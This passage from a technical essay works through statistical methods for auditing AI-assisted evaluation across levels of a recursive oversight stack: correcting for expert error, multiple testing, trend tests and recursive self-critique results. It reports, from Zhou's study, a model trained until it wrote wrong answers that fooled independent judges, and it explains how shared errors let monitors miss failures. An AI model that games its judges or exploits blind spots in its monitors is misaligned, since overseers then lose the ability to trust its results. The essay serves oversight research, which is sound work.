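A single error rate for experts does not distinguish rejecting sound work from accepting unsound work. In *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026), two annotators scored whether the two database entries in each of 102 pairs described the same thing, and the researchers already knew the answers. The annotators' average scores were right on all 50 matching pairs but on only 82.7% of the 52 non-matching ones. At those rates, they would be wrong about 9% of the time on an even mix of pairs and about 16% of the time if nine in ten pairs were non-matching, even though their accuracy on each kind of pair had not changed.

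AI judges' errors can be far more lopsided. When assessing whether the agent had handled the request correctly, Im's judge wrongly passed an estimated 39.9% of all episodes and wrongly failed 1.8%.

The standard correction for unequal rates comes from medical screening, where Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978. Let $f$ be the chance that an expert rejects a sound item, and $g$ the chance that she accepts an unsound one. Take the items that the assisted judge accepted, and say that the expert calls a share $u$ of them unsound. If the true share is $U$, then

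$$u = (1-g)\,U + f\,(1-U), \qquad \text{so} \qquad U = \frac{u-f}{1-f-g}.$$

The same calculation for the rejected items, with $f$ and $g$ swapped, gives the share that was really sound. The correction assumes that an expert's chance of error depends only on whether the item is sound, not on whether the assisted judge accepted it.

At level 3, experts called 36 of the 150 accepted chapters unsound, or 24%. If $f$ and $g$ are both 15%, the corrected share is 12.9%. If experts instead reject 20% of sound chapters and accept 4% of unsound ones, the corrected share is only 5.3%, but they would disagree with each other about as often (25.6% of the time instead of 25.5%). The overseers can't distinguish these cases using the duplicate disagreement rate, so they need to estimate $f$ and $g$ separately.

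Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the Rogan–Gladen correction to AI judges and give a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in the error rates. In their example, a judge passes 30% of wrong answers and fails 10% of right ones. Its raw score is too high when the true accuracy is below 75% and too low when it is above. Without their small-sample adjustments, the variance is

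$$\text{Var}(\hat U) \approx \frac{1}{(1-f-g)^2}\left[\frac{u(1-u)}{n} + \frac{(1-U)^2 f(1-f)}{n_s} + \frac{U^2 g(1-g)}{n_u}\right],$$

where $n$ is the number of audited items and $n_s$ and $n_u$ are the numbers of known sound and known unsound items used to estimate $f$ and $g$. Suppose the overseers estimate both rates at 15%, from 100 known chapters of each kind. The interval for accepted chapters then runs from 0% to about 26%. Almost all the uncertainty about the experts comes from $f$, since most accepted chapters are sound. The overseers should therefore spend more of their effort on known sound chapters. Lee and colleagues follow the same reasoning when they run a small pilot first and then decide how many examples of each kind to label.

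Lee and colleagues treat human verdicts as the truth and correct the AI. Using the same algebra to correct human experts is an extension by argument, although *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) does include an extension to imperfect human labels. That paper also shows that correcting a weak judge can take many human labels. It compares two ways of estimating an AI model's accuracy: having people check a random sample of its answers, and having people measure the error rates of an AI judge that then checks every answer. Even assuming ideal conditions for the judge, the second method needed fewer human labels for only 6 of 56 pairs of model and judge on a text benchmark, and for none on a benchmark with images. One judge that was right 84% of the time would still have required four times as many human labels as direct checking.

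Error rates measured in one setting may not hold in another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) analyses the effect of measuring a judge's error rates once and applying them to several models. Any mismatch in the rates is multiplied by $1/J$, where $J$ is $1-f-g$ in the notation above. Applying the sentence auditors' 5% error rate to chapters would be the same mistake.

### Ways to estimate expert error

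Blind duplicates are only one source of information about the experts, and each of the alternatives rests on a different assumption.

| Method | Assumption | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Blind duplicates | Experts are equally good and err independently of each other | Errors on the same hard items make experts look too good |
| Adjudication | The adjudicator is right, and so are verdicts that agree | Errors common to judge and expert stay hidden |
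| Items with known answers | Experts err as often on them as on ordinary items | Easy test items make experts look too good |
| Dawid–Skene model | Three or more raters err independently, given the right answer | The model takes a shared error for the truth |
| Hui–Walter model | Two groups of items differ in their share of sound work, but raters' error rates are the same in both | Estimates can be wrong in either direction |

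**Adjudication.** A third expert reviews each disagreement and decides who was wrong. This can settle the dispute over level 3 quickly, since the two explanations predict different results. If experts err 5% of the time and assisted judges 17.8%, the judges should be at fault in about 34 of the 42 disagreements. If the rates are 15% and 8.6%, the judges should be at fault in only about 15.

Published adjudications differ widely on whether disagreements come from errors in the evaluation being checked or in the standard used to check it. When an independent human coder and an AI-assisted first pass disagreed on 177 of 900 codes, Chen and colleagues gave both versions to a third reader, in random order and without naming their source. The reader upheld the human in 174 cases, so almost all the disagreements came from errors in the first pass. In *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026), a study of medical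 questions about images, an AI judge disagreed with an automatic comparison against the reference answer on 2,682 of 128,613 items. An annotator checked 150 of these and found the AI judge right in 91.3%, so most of the disagreements came from errors in the automatic comparison, which was the standard.

*Adapt or Calibrate?* concludes that its judge is at least 99.8% accurate on these items. Nobody adjudicated the items on which the judge and the comparison agreed, so this follows only if the two were never wrong together. In the running example, the model with 15% expert error predicts that both verdicts are wrong on two or three of the 158 chapters where they agree. An adjudicator who also reads a random sample of agreements has some chance of finding them.

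**Items with known answers.** The overseers mix in items whose status they already know and count the experts' mistakes to estimate $f$ and $g$ directly. For chapters, they could take some that several experts have verified at length and insert a contradiction or a misreported source into half of them. They need a fairly large number of known items to get precise estimates. For example, the annotators who compared database entries got 9 of 52 non-matching pairs wrong, which gives a 95% interval of 9% to 30% for their error rate.

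The test conditions also have to match those of ordinary audits. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) cites a drop in accuracy of 5 to 18 percentage points when AI judges lose access to a reference answer. Experts who get more material or time for the test items will similarly look more accurate than they are. Planted errors may also be easier to find than natural ones, because natural ones have already got past the author and the assisted judge.

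**Latent-class models** estimate each annotator's error rates without knowing any right answers. The best known is Dawid and Skene's (1979). *STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of it to score AI systems from conflicting human labels. The algorithm starts from the majority verdict on each item. It estimates how often each annotator gives each label for each true answer, uses those rates to recalculate the probability of each answer, and repeats the two steps until the results settle. An annotator who often disagrees with the likely answers gradually loses influence.

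With three raters and yes-or-no items, there are seven unknowns: two error rates for each rater and the share of sound items. The eight possible combinations of verdicts give seven independent proportions, just enough to estimate the unknowns. Duplicate audits already provide the necessary data, since the two experts and the assisted judge make three raters. The model also requires the assumption that raters are right more often than wrong. Without it, swapping "sound" and "unsound" throughout would fit the data equally well.

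Hui and Walter's 1980 method needs only two raters because it uses two groups of items, which give six independent proportions for estimating six unknowns. The method requires each rater to have the same error rates in both groups. Two levels are therefore a poor choice of groups, since the overseers have good reason to think that chapters are harder to judge than sections. Chapters written by a weaker and a stronger AI system might work, provided that the weaker system's errors are no easier to spot.

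*Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (2024) tested the Hui–Walter approach on pairs of machine-learning classifiers. In one experiment, the intervals for the share of positive cases missed the true value in both groups. In another, which split income data by sex, the interval for men contained the true value, but the interval for women missed it by 0.007.

All these models can fit well and still be wrong if raters make the same mistakes. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) therefore allows judges' errors to depend on each other, and *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error* allows correlation between repeated judgments of one item. Three raters provide no spare information to estimate this dependence, so the overseers would have to add raters or make further assumptions.

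### How often experts agree in practice

Expert error of 15% is not a pessimistic guess. Im's episodes came from tau2-bench, a benchmark in which AI agents serve airline and retail customers under a written policy. Im and a product manager from the same organization labelled 120 of the episodes without seeing each other's labels or any automatic score.

*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) studied how AI models reply when users challenge their answers. One expert labelled 320 replies, and a second labelled 100 of them blind. Each question had three or four possible labels.

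| Study | Question | Agreement between two people | Agreement of AI judge with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Im | Did the agent handle the request correctly? | 84.2% | 58.4% |
| Im | Did it change data only when it should? | 75.0% | 57.5% |
| Im | Did it comply with the policy? | 65.0%, later 74.2% | 67.2% |
| Alnasser and colleagues | Did the model keep its claim? | 69.0% | 70.9% |
| Alnasser and colleagues | Whose authority did it rely on? | 82.0% | 91.2% |
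| Alnasser and colleagues | How did it treat the user? | 89.0% | 86.9% |
| Alnasser and colleagues | What support did it offer? | 70.0% | 79.7% |

Im compared the AI judge with the final labels, set after the annotators had settled their differences, and weighted the episodes to represent all 2,160. The figures for the two people are unweighted. Im chose the 120 episodes partly based on how the automatic evaluators had disagreed about them, so hard cases may be over-represented.

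The duplicate formula converts the annotators' first-round disagreement into error rates of about 9% for task handling, 15% for data changes and 23% for policy compliance. The rates differ even though the same two people read the same episodes, so a single $h$ for "our experts" would have been wrong for at least two of the three questions.

Some of this comes from ambiguity in the question rather than carelessness. After the first round, Im's annotators met once to agree on a criterion for compliance, then judged the episodes again independently. Raw agreement rose by nine points, but Cohen's kappa, which discounts chance agreement, fell from 0.317 to 0.306. Both annotators had started to answer "compliant" more often, which makes chance agreement more likely. A rule that always answers "compliant" would have matched the final labels on an estimated 68.8% of episodes, more than any of the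 four automatic evaluators in Im's main comparison.

The two annotators then resolved the remaining 80 conflicting labels in a joint meeting. This is weaker than adjudication by an outsider, because the annotators could not correct errors they had both missed. Im did repeat the analysis using only the labels on which the two had agreed independently, and the main results held except for the ranking of evaluators on policy compliance.

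In the study by Alnasser and colleagues, the AI judge agreed with the first expert more often than the second expert did on three of the four questions. By the quick check given earlier, the judge would be more accurate than an expert, but the result for the first question is evidence against this. A judge with good accuracy and independent errors should match the verdicts two experts share more often than it matches one expert, because shared verdicts are more likely to be right. When both experts chose the same label for the model's claim, the judge matched them only 44.9% of the time. That figure is based on fewer replies than the 70.9% in the table, but the gap is large. On the other three questions, the judge matched the shared verdict 84% to 96% of the time.

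### When experts and assisted judges make the same mistakes

The correction so far removes disagreements that are the experts' fault. The opposite problem is agreement on a wrong verdict, which makes the assisted judgments look better than they are. If the two are wrong together on a share $c$ of the items, then

$$D = e + h - 2c.$$

Independence means that $c$ equals $eh$. Without that assumption, $e$ can be anywhere between $|D-h|$ and $D+h$. For chapters, with 21% disagreement and 15% expert error, $e$ can be anywhere from 6% to 36%.

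Duplicate audits don't reveal errors that both experts miss. Suppose that 10% of chapters contain an error that the assisted judge and every expert miss, perhaps because it involves a statistical method none of them knows well, and that errors on the other 90% are independent. The disagreement rates of 21% and 25.5% are consistent with this, but the true error rate of the assisted judgments would be 18.5% instead of 8.6%, and the apparent failure at level 3 would be real.

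Showing experts the assisted verdict has a similar effect. If experts who would otherwise disagree with it defer to it a third of the time, measured disagreement on chapters falls from 21% to 14%. With $h$ at 5%, the corrected error rate would then be 10%, when it should be 17.8%.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), the self-play study mentioned earlier, shows how training can make shared mistakes more common. A small language model answered school mathematics questions in a format that suppressed its reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. The model then judged its own answers without a reference solution, and Zhou trained it to prefer the ones it had accepted. The share of answers the judge accepted rose without any gain in accuracy because the model had learned to write wrong answers that looked right.

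A judge that was based on Google's Gemma and had played no part in the training also accepted 92% of the wrong answers after training, up from 76%. In one run on 1,319 test questions, a panel of three judges accepted an answer only if all three agreed. It accepted 581 wrong answers, compared with about 497 expected if the judges' errors were independent.

In Chen and colleagues' general formula, if the auditor shares a fraction $\lambda$ of the original judge's bias, the audited improvement is off by $\lambda$ times the change in that bias. Even a small overlap can matter if training keeps increasing the bias. Zhou's experiment did not include human experts, and an expert in mathematics would have caught these errors easily. The worry applies to material that experts, too, have to judge by whether an argument looks convincing.

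Zhou also found a remedy, which is to make the judge write down its own answer before comparing. In a test on 128 questions, a judge that did this accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, even though it could see the proposed answer throughout. When the judge was instead told to recompute the answer and reject if uncertain, it still accepted 71.9%. If its own answer is really independent, the judge accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake, so the remedy needs a judge that can solve the problem. In a coding test, the remedy made the smallest model's judgments slightly worse, because most of that model's own solutions were wrong.

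This suggests that expert audits should do more than hide the assisted verdict. An expert could work out the answer to a chapter's main question from the sources before reading the chapter's answer. For judgments without a short answer, such as whether a section establishes its claims, she might write down beforehand what evidence would be enough. Zhou leaves this kind of commitment to future work, so its value for long reports is untested.

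The overseers can also measure the overlap. They collect items that the assisted judge is known to have got wrong and let experts audit them blind, mixed with items it got right. Let $k$ be the share of the judge's errors that the experts miss, and $h_0$ the share of its correct verdicts that they wrongly dispute. Then

$$e = \frac{D-h_0}{1-k-h_0},$$

which is the Rogan–Gladen correction again, with the judge's error in place of the disease. If $D$ is 21% and $h_0$ is 15%, the error rate for chapters is 8.6% when experts miss 15% of the judge's errors and 17.1% when they miss half of them. The collection can only contain errors that somebody eventually discovered, so the experts probably miss a larger share of the judge's errors in ordinary audits than in this test.

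## Locating the failing level in a fixed set of audits

Suppose the overseers have finished their 200 audits at each level and want to know where evaluation fails. They may want the lowest level whose error rate they can show to be above the tolerance, since they should stop relying on its verdicts. They may want the highest level up to which they can show that error is within the tolerance, since they can rely on verdicts up to that level. Or they may want the two neighbouring levels between which error rises most, since that is a sensible place to look for a cause. The same audits can be enough to answer one of these questions but not the others.

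### Why some levels stay undetermined

With a tolerance of 10% and experts who err 5% of the time, the overseers should accept up to 14% disagreement, or 28 disagreements in 200 audits. They can conclude that a level exceeds this limit only if the count is too high to be plausible at a true rate of 14%, and that it meets the limit only if the count is too low to be plausible at that rate. For a single test at the usual 5% significance level, 37 or more disagreements are enough to conclude that the level exceeds the limit, 19 or fewer are enough to conclude that it meets the limit, and counts from 20 to 36 support neither conclusion.

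Each p-value below is the probability of a count at least as high, or at least as low, as the observed one if the true disagreement rate were exactly 14%.

| Level | Disagreements in 200 | p-value for "above 14%" | p-value for "below 14%" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0.96 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 22 | 0.91 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 24 | 0.82 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 42 | 0.004 | over 0.99 |
| 4 | 50 | 0.00003 | over 0.99 |

Levels 3 and 4 exceed the limit. But the overseers can't certify any level, including level 0, where experts disagreed with only 10% of the verdicts. Levels 0 to 2 are undetermined. Level 3 is the first to fail a test, but that doesn't show that evaluation works at the levels below it, which only more audits can settle.

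### Testing every level separately

Running five tests makes a false alarm more likely than running one. If every level's true disagreement rate were exactly at the limit, five independent tests at 5% significance would raise at least one false alarm up to 23% of the time. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) addresses the same problem in drug trials that measure several outcomes.

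The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of the five p-values has to be below 1%. It flags levels 3 and 4. Holm's method gives the same protection against false alarms and flags at least as many levels. The overseers sort the p-values and compare the smallest with 5%/5, the next with 5%/4, then 5%/3 and so on, stopping at the first that is too large. Here 0.00003 is below 1%, 0.004 is below 1.25%, and 0.82 is above 1.67%, so Holm's method flags the same two levels. If experts had disagreed with 40 chapter verdicts instead of 42, the p-value for level 3 would have been 0.012, and only Holm's method would have flagged that level.

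Neither method assumes that the tests are independent or that error rises with level. The tests for certifying levels carry a separate 5% risk, so overseers who want at most a 5% chance of any false statement, in either direction, can allow a 2.5% risk for each set of tests.

### Certifying levels from the bottom up

The overseers could certify levels in order, since a level is of little use if the ones below it are unsound. They test whether level 0 is below the limit, at the full 5%. If it passes, they test level 1, also at 5%, and continue until a level fails. This procedure, called fixed-sequence testing, doesn't require splitting the 5% across levels, because a false certification can happen only if the first level that actually exceeds the limit passes its test, which has a probability of at most 5%.

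A version of this procedure exists for language models. *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (2022) describes a model that can stop computing early when its confidence is above a threshold. The researchers tested thresholds from strict to lax, stopped at the first that failed, and used the last that had passed. They tested in a fixed order because performance was roughly monotonic in the threshold. Their statistical framework, Learn then Test, is also a source for *Trust or Escalate* (2024), which guarantees agreement with people by choosing which AI judge to trust and when. Neither paper tests a stack of assisted judgments.

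In the running example, the procedure stops immediately because level 0 has a p-value of 0.059. With one fewer disagreement, the p-value would have been 0.037, but level 1, with 22 disagreements, would then have failed. The guarantee doesn't depend on error rising with level, but the procedure works badly if an early level is close to the limit or has few audits.

The overseers would need more audits to certify the lower levels. If the true disagreement rates are 10%, 11% and 12%, an 80% chance of passing requires about 420 audits at level 0, 770 at level 1 and 1,800 at level 2. The required number grows quickly because the gap between the true rate and the limit shrinks from four percentage points to two. Auditing each level the same number of times is therefore a poor design for certification.

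Assuming that disagreement never falls from one level to the next can partly make up for the missing audits. Under this assumption, if the disagreement rate at level 0 is above 14%, the rate at level 1 is too, so the overseers can test level 0 with the audits from both levels. These 400 audits contain 42 disagreements, which gives a p-value of 0.02, so level 0 passes. The same test for level 1, using the audits from levels 1 and 2, gives a p-value of 0.08, so level 1 fails. The overseers must decide to pool the audits before they see the counts. The assumption must also be correct, because otherwise a low rate at level 1 could hide a rate above 14% at level 0.

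### Trend tests and the lowest harmful dose

Toxicologists have a similar problem when they give groups of animals increasing doses of a chemical to find the lowest harmful dose. A level corresponds to a dose, and level 0 to the untreated control group. Toxicologists usually expect harm to increase with dose, and tests that use this expectation can detect harm with fewer animals. In a simulation in *Linear Mixed Effects Models under Inequality Constraints with Applications*, the standard F-test, which ignores the order, had only a 58% chance of detecting a difference among four groups of 12.

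For yes-or-no outcomes such as disagreements, the usual trend test is the Cochran–Armitage test. With level numbers $s_k$ from 0 to 4 and an overall disagreement rate $\bar p$, it computes

$$z = \frac{\sum_k s_k\,(d_k - n_k\bar p)}{\sqrt{\bar p(1-\bar p)\left[\sum_k n_k s_k^2 - \left(\sum_k n_k s_k\right)^2/N\right]}}$$

where $N$ is the total number of audits. The numerator is large when the higher levels have more than their share of disagreements. In the example $\bar p$ is 15.8% and $z$ is 80/16.3, or 4.9, so disagreement almost certainly rises with level. But counts of 16, 24, 32, 40 and 48, an even rise of four points per level, would give 4.9 as well. The test shows that there is a rise and gives no information about where it happens.

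*Revised guidance on the risk assessment of plant protection products on bees* prescribes a step-down procedure for finding where an effect begins. If the trend across all doses is significant, the analyst drops the highest dose and retests until the trend is no longer significant. The highest dose still included is the no-effect concentration. With the overseers' data, $z$ falls from 4.9 to 3.1 when level 4 is dropped and to 0.6 when level 3 is dropped as well, so level 2 would be the highest level with no effect.

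Williams' test, from the early 1970s, also starts at the top, but compares each dose with the control. It first replaces the observed averages with *order-restricted estimates*, the values that fit the data best without ever decreasing. For audits, the estimate at level $k$ is

$$\tilde p_k = \max_{i \le k}\ \min_{j \ge k}\ \frac{d_i + \dots + d_j}{n_i + \dots + n_j}.$$

Whenever a rate is lower than the one before it, the analyst pools the two levels, and repeats this until no decrease is left. If the section audits had produced 18 disagreements, the rates at levels 0 to 2 would have been 10%, 11% and 9%, and pooling would have made all three 10%. The actual rates already increase, so they need no pooling.

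Williams designed the test for measurements such as body weight. An approximate version for proportions divides each level's difference from level 0 by its standard error, which gives 3.9 for level 4, 3.0 for level 3 and 0.6 for level 2. The critical value is slightly above 1.645, so level 3 is the lowest "harmful dose". The order-restricted step replaces a correction for multiple comparisons. Toxicologists have sometimes omitted that correction. According to *A Survival-Adjusted Quantal-Response Test for Analysis of Tumor Incidence Rates*, the US National Toxicology Program's pairwise tests did not adjust for the number of doses compared with the control.

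Both procedures compare higher levels with level 0, so they would detect nothing wrong in a system where every level has 30% errors. They also treat a failure to detect an effect as evidence of safety. With a tenth of the audits and the same rates, the trend across all five levels would have a $z$ of about 1.6, just short of significance, and the step-down procedure would detect no effect at any level, so auditing less would lead overseers to approve more of the system. Testing each level against a tolerance, with separate tests for exceeding and meeting it, avoids both problems.

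### When error does not rise steadily

Error may also fall at a higher level. A question about a whole section can be easier than one about a dense paragraph, and a section judge may notice mistakes that the paragraph judges missed. If only the section task (level 2) is badly designed, the error counts for levels 0 to 4 might be 20, 22, 50, 22 and 20. The trend statistic would then be exactly zero. Order-restricted estimates would give 15.3% for levels 2 to 4, which understates the error rate at level 2 and overstates it at levels 3 and 4. Separate tests with Holm's correction would easily identify level 2.

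Toxicologists let the data influence which test they use. In *Effects of the PPARα Agonist and Widely Used Antihyperlipidemic Drug Gemfibrozil*, the researchers first ran a trend test and used the result to choose between Williams' test and Dunnett's test, which compares each dose with the control without assuming a trend. Overseers have less reason to expect a steady rise across levels, so they would do better to make the separate tests of each level their main analysis and report the trend as a supplement.

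### Searching for a break between levels

To look for the largest jump directly, the overseers can fit a model in which one disagreement rate applies up to level $j$ and another applies above it. They try every $j$ and see how much better the model fits than a single rate for all levels. For a group with $D$ disagreements in $N$ audits, the log-likelihood is $\ell = D\ln\hat p + (N-D)\ln(1-\hat p)$, with $\hat p = D/N$, and the improvement is

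$$G_j = 2\left[\ell_{\text{levels } 0 \text{ to } j} + \ell_{\text{levels above } j} - \ell_{\text{all levels}}\right].$$

| Break between levels | Rate below | Rate above | $G$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 10.0% | 17.3% | 6.9 |
| 1 and 2 | 10.5% | 19.3% | 14.7 |
| 2 and 3 | 11.0% | 23.0% | 25.4 |
| 3 and 4 | 13.5% | 25.0% | 14.5 |

The test statistic for the best break is well above 6.2, the approximate threshold for significance after a Bonferroni correction for trying four breaks. The data are also about 200 times as likely under this break as under either neighbouring one, so if there is exactly one break, it is almost certainly between sections and chapters.

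There may be no break at all. A model in which the log-odds of disagreement rise by the same amount at every level improves on the single rate by 24.5, nearly as much as the best break, which improves on it by 25.4. These audits are not enough to distinguish a sudden failure at level 3 from a gradual decline. The evidence for a difference between sections and chapters is also weaker than the 25.4 suggests. Their rates, 12% and 21%, differ with a two-sided p-value of 0.015, or 0.06 after correction for four pairs of neighbouring levels. Most of the support for the break model comes from the contrast between the three lower levels and the two higher ones, not from the step between sections and chapters.

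The search also assumes a single break. With the counts of 20, 22, 50, 22 and 20, where only level 2 is bad, the breaks just below and just above that level tie for the highest $G$, 5.0, which isn't significant.

### The same audits with better estimates of expert error

All these results are based on the assumption that experts err 5% of the time at every level. The experts' error rate estimated from the duplicate audits is 15% for chapters and whole reports, which raises the limit at those levels from 14% to 22%, or 44 disagreements in 200.

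| Question | Experts err 5% everywhere | Experts err 15% at levels 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First level shown to exceed the tolerance | 3 | None |
| Last level shown to meet the tolerance | None | None |
| Best single break in the error rate | Between 2 and 3, $G$ = 25 | Between 3 and 4, $G$ = 3, not significant |

Level 3 now has fewer disagreements than the limit allows. Level 4 has more, but the p-value is 0.17. Every level is undetermined, and the apparently clear break came largely from a change in the experts' accuracy. The second column still treats 15% as exact, although it is a sample estimate, so the evidence against level 4 is weaker than the p-value of 0.17 suggests.

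Corrections for multiple testing cannot fix this kind of mistake, because they only limit false alarms due to chance. Arawjo demonstrated this with an AI judge whose scores appeared to show differences among four equally good conditions. After he corrected for the judge's bias using 30 human-labelled items per condition, the overall test had a p-value of 0.31 and no pairwise difference remained significant. He repeated the analysis with 300 random choices of those items, and each time a researcher who skipped the bias correction would have reported a false result. The judge's agreement with people still looked reassuring, with a median kappa of 0.63.

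### Recursive self-critiquing

The experiments by Wen and colleagues are among the few that report accuracy at several successive levels. Each critic reads two earlier answers and then gives their own. A second-order critic judges two critiques, and a third-order critic judges two second-order critiques. The order of a critique therefore serves as its level, although in the first set of experiments people wrote everything without AI assistance.

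The 32 participants had bachelor's degrees, and most had worked full-time as data annotators. They had up to 20 minutes per question at each stage. Each task had 64 multiple-choice questions from Chinese examinations. Third-order critiques exist for only two tasks.

| People judging people | Response | Critique | Second order | Third order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading (CET-6) | 49.11% | 58.13% | 60.94% | 67.19% |
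| Mathematics | 66.29% | 82.50% | 90.62% | 93.75% |
| Chinese reading | 71.56% | 78.65% | 84.38% | – |
| Figure reasoning | 65.00% | 75.00% | 79.69% | – |
| Civil service exam | 69.69% | 84.38% | 85.94% | – |

Accuracy rose at every step, so a method that assumes error never falls from one order to the next would be wrong. Confidence mostly rose too, and participants generally needed the same time or less. But each higher order also uses more total effort. Wen and colleagues count a second-order critique as equal in effort to five responses, and compare it with majority votes of equal effort. Second-order critiques beat a vote among first-order critiques by 4.0 points in mathematics, 2.6 in figure reasoning, 1.0 in the civil service exam and 0.2 in English, and tied with it in Chinese. With 64 questions, a four-point difference is fewer than three questions. On some tasks, most of the improvement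 from first to second order may therefore come from the extra effort.

In the second set of experiments, the AI models Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-72B wrote all the earlier stages, and people judged only the last one. The questions were harder mathematics problems and reading comprehension from TEM4, an exam for English majors. Wen and colleagues removed questions that the models always or never got right.

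| People judging AI | Human response | Critique | Second order | Third order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B | 43.75% | 53.12% | 56.25% | 54.69% |
| Mathematics, 72B | 43.75% | 68.75% | 70.31% | 65.62% |
| English, 7B | 34.38% | 59.38% | 67.19% | 64.06% |
| English, 72B | 34.38% | 67.19% | 64.06% | 71.88% |

The results show no sign that oversight starts to fail at third order, but the percentages fit 64 questions per row, which is too few to rule it out. Over all four rows, people answered 165 of 256 questions correctly at second order and 164 at third. Three rows fell by one, two and three questions, and the fourth rose by five. The largest fall was from 70.31% to 65.62%, or from 45 right answers to 42. If exactly three questions changed in that row, all from right to wrong, a paired test would give a p-value of 0.25, and further changes in both directions would weaken the evidence.

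Human accuracy alone also leaves out how good the AI's own verdicts were.

| AI accuracy | Response | Critique | Second order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B | 46.09% | 47.66% | 50.78% |
| Mathematics, 72B | 63.28% | 61.72% | 64.06% |
| English, 7B | 52.34% | 61.72% | 64.84% |
| English, 72B | 65.62% | 65.62% | 67.97% |

People were more accurate than the AI outputs they were judging in 10 of 12 comparisons. Their average advantage was 5.3 points for first-order and second-order critiques, but only 2.2 for third-order ones. With so few questions, that decline could easily be chance. If it is real, the third human check adds little, though it doesn't make the verdicts worse.

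In the third set, where AI models did everything, critiques of any order struggled to beat the original responses across most models and datasets. Wen and colleagues also reported results for two models, again only on questions that each model got right less than 70% of the time.

| AI judging AI | Response | Critique | Second order | Third order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2 9B, MATH | 22.82% | 26.14% | 26.90% | 27.32% |
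| Gemma2 9B, GPQA | 19.68% | 24.43% | 22.60% | 22.63% |
| Gemma2 9B, TruthfulQA | 24.74% | 39.98% | 34.67% | 37.26% |
| Gemma2 9B, MMLU-Pro | 22.31% | 32.95% | 32.25% | 31.79% |
| Gemma2 9B, BoolQ | 31.36% | 32.59% | 29.67% | 32.44% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, MATH | 31.69% | 34.56% | 35.19% | 35.89% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, GPQA | 22.09% | 23.84% | 23.30% | 24.26% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, TruthfulQA | 25.73% | 39.57% | 37.87% | 38.66% |
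| Qwen2.5 14B, MMLU-Pro | 34.71% | 35.50% | 35.78% | 36.83% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, BoolQ | 25.98% | 27.14% | 26.53% | 28.16% |

The first critique helped in all ten rows. The second-order critique was worse than the first in seven rows, and the third-order critique was better than the second in nine. The initial gain is probably inflated, because choosing questions with low response accuracy also selects cases where accuracy was low by chance. When only one of the two inputs was right, the models picked the right answer only about half the time at every order (42% to 56%), so more layers of critique did little to help them tell which input was right.

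All these experiments took their ground truth from answer keys rather than expert audits. This avoids most of the problems caused by expert error and lets the tests compare accuracy with a tolerance directly. Even so, the best result in the study, 60 of 64 correct in mathematics at third order, would not certify an error rate below 10% (p = 0.22). Recursive evaluation is also least necessary for questions that have answer keys.

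### Whether auditing cost grows exponentially with depth

If the number of audits needed grew exponentially with the number of levels, locating a failure in a deep stack would be hopeless. Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, makes a claim of this kind for AI pipelines. With $K$ components, he argues, verification requires on the order of

$$m = \frac{L^K \varepsilon}{\delta^3}$$

labelled examples, where $\varepsilon$ is the error rate and $\delta$ the desired precision. At $L = 2$, a chain of ten reasoning steps would cost 1,024 times as much to verify as a single step.

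Wang wants to verify *calibration error*, the average gap between a system's stated confidence and its actual accuracy. To estimate it, an auditor sorts the outputs into $B$ bins by confidence and measures the gap in each. Wide bins can hide gaps that cancel out, causing an error of up to $L/B$, where $L$ limits how quickly the gap can change with confidence. Narrow bins contain few of the $m$ audited examples, causing an error of about $\sqrt{\varepsilon B/m}$. The best choice of $B$ leaves a total error of about $(L\varepsilon/m)^{1/3}$, so reducing the error to $\delta$ takes about $L\varepsilon/\delta^3$ examples. When $K$ components feed into each other and each has the same $L$, the gap at the end can change up to about $L^K$ times as fast as confidence, so the number of examples needed can grow exponentially with $K$.

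Separate audits of each level measure the share of wrong verdicts at that level, which is simpler than calibration error because it requires no bins and no assumption about $L$. Wang gives the corresponding limit on precision for accuracy as $2\sqrt{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)/n}$, which contains neither $L$ nor $K$. On the 14,042 questions of the benchmark MMLU, with an error rate of 16%, he puts that limit at 0.6 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for calibration error.

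Estimating a disagreement rate of 10% to within four points takes about 216 audits per level, so ten levels need twice as many audits as five. For 95% confidence that all the intervals are correct at once, a Bonferroni correction raises the number to about 373 audits per level for five levels and 443 for ten. The total then grows from about 1,900 audits to 4,400, a factor of 2.4. Under the exponential formula with $L = 2$, going from five levels to ten would multiply the number of audits by 32.

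A stricter tolerance at each level can make the number of audits grow faster with depth. Suppose the overseers allow 10% error in total and divide it equally among the levels. With perfect experts and no disagreements, they need 149 audits per level to certify an error rate of at most 2% at each of five levels, and 299 per level to certify at most 1% at each of ten. Doubling the depth roughly quadruples the total, from 745 audits to 2,990, which is still much slower than exponential growth.

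The exponential claim is weaker than it sounds, even for calibration. $L^K$ is an upper limit on how fast the gap can change, and Wang acknowledges that he assumes the worst case and that components with $L$ below 1 would lower the limit. His only evidence from real models is one two-stage pipeline, whose estimated $L$ was 2.16 times that of a single model. He also proves that an auditor who can choose which confidence levels to test reaches a precision of about $\sqrt{\varepsilon/m}$, which does not depend on $L$.

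The number of audits is the same at every level, but the reading time for each one grows exponentially. In the running example, a paragraph has 5 sentences, a section 30, a chapter 150 and a report 600. For 200 audits of total error at each level, experts would have to check about 157,000 sentences against their sources, 120,000 of them in whole reports. Audits of local error avoid most of this reading.

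## Testing each level as audits arrive

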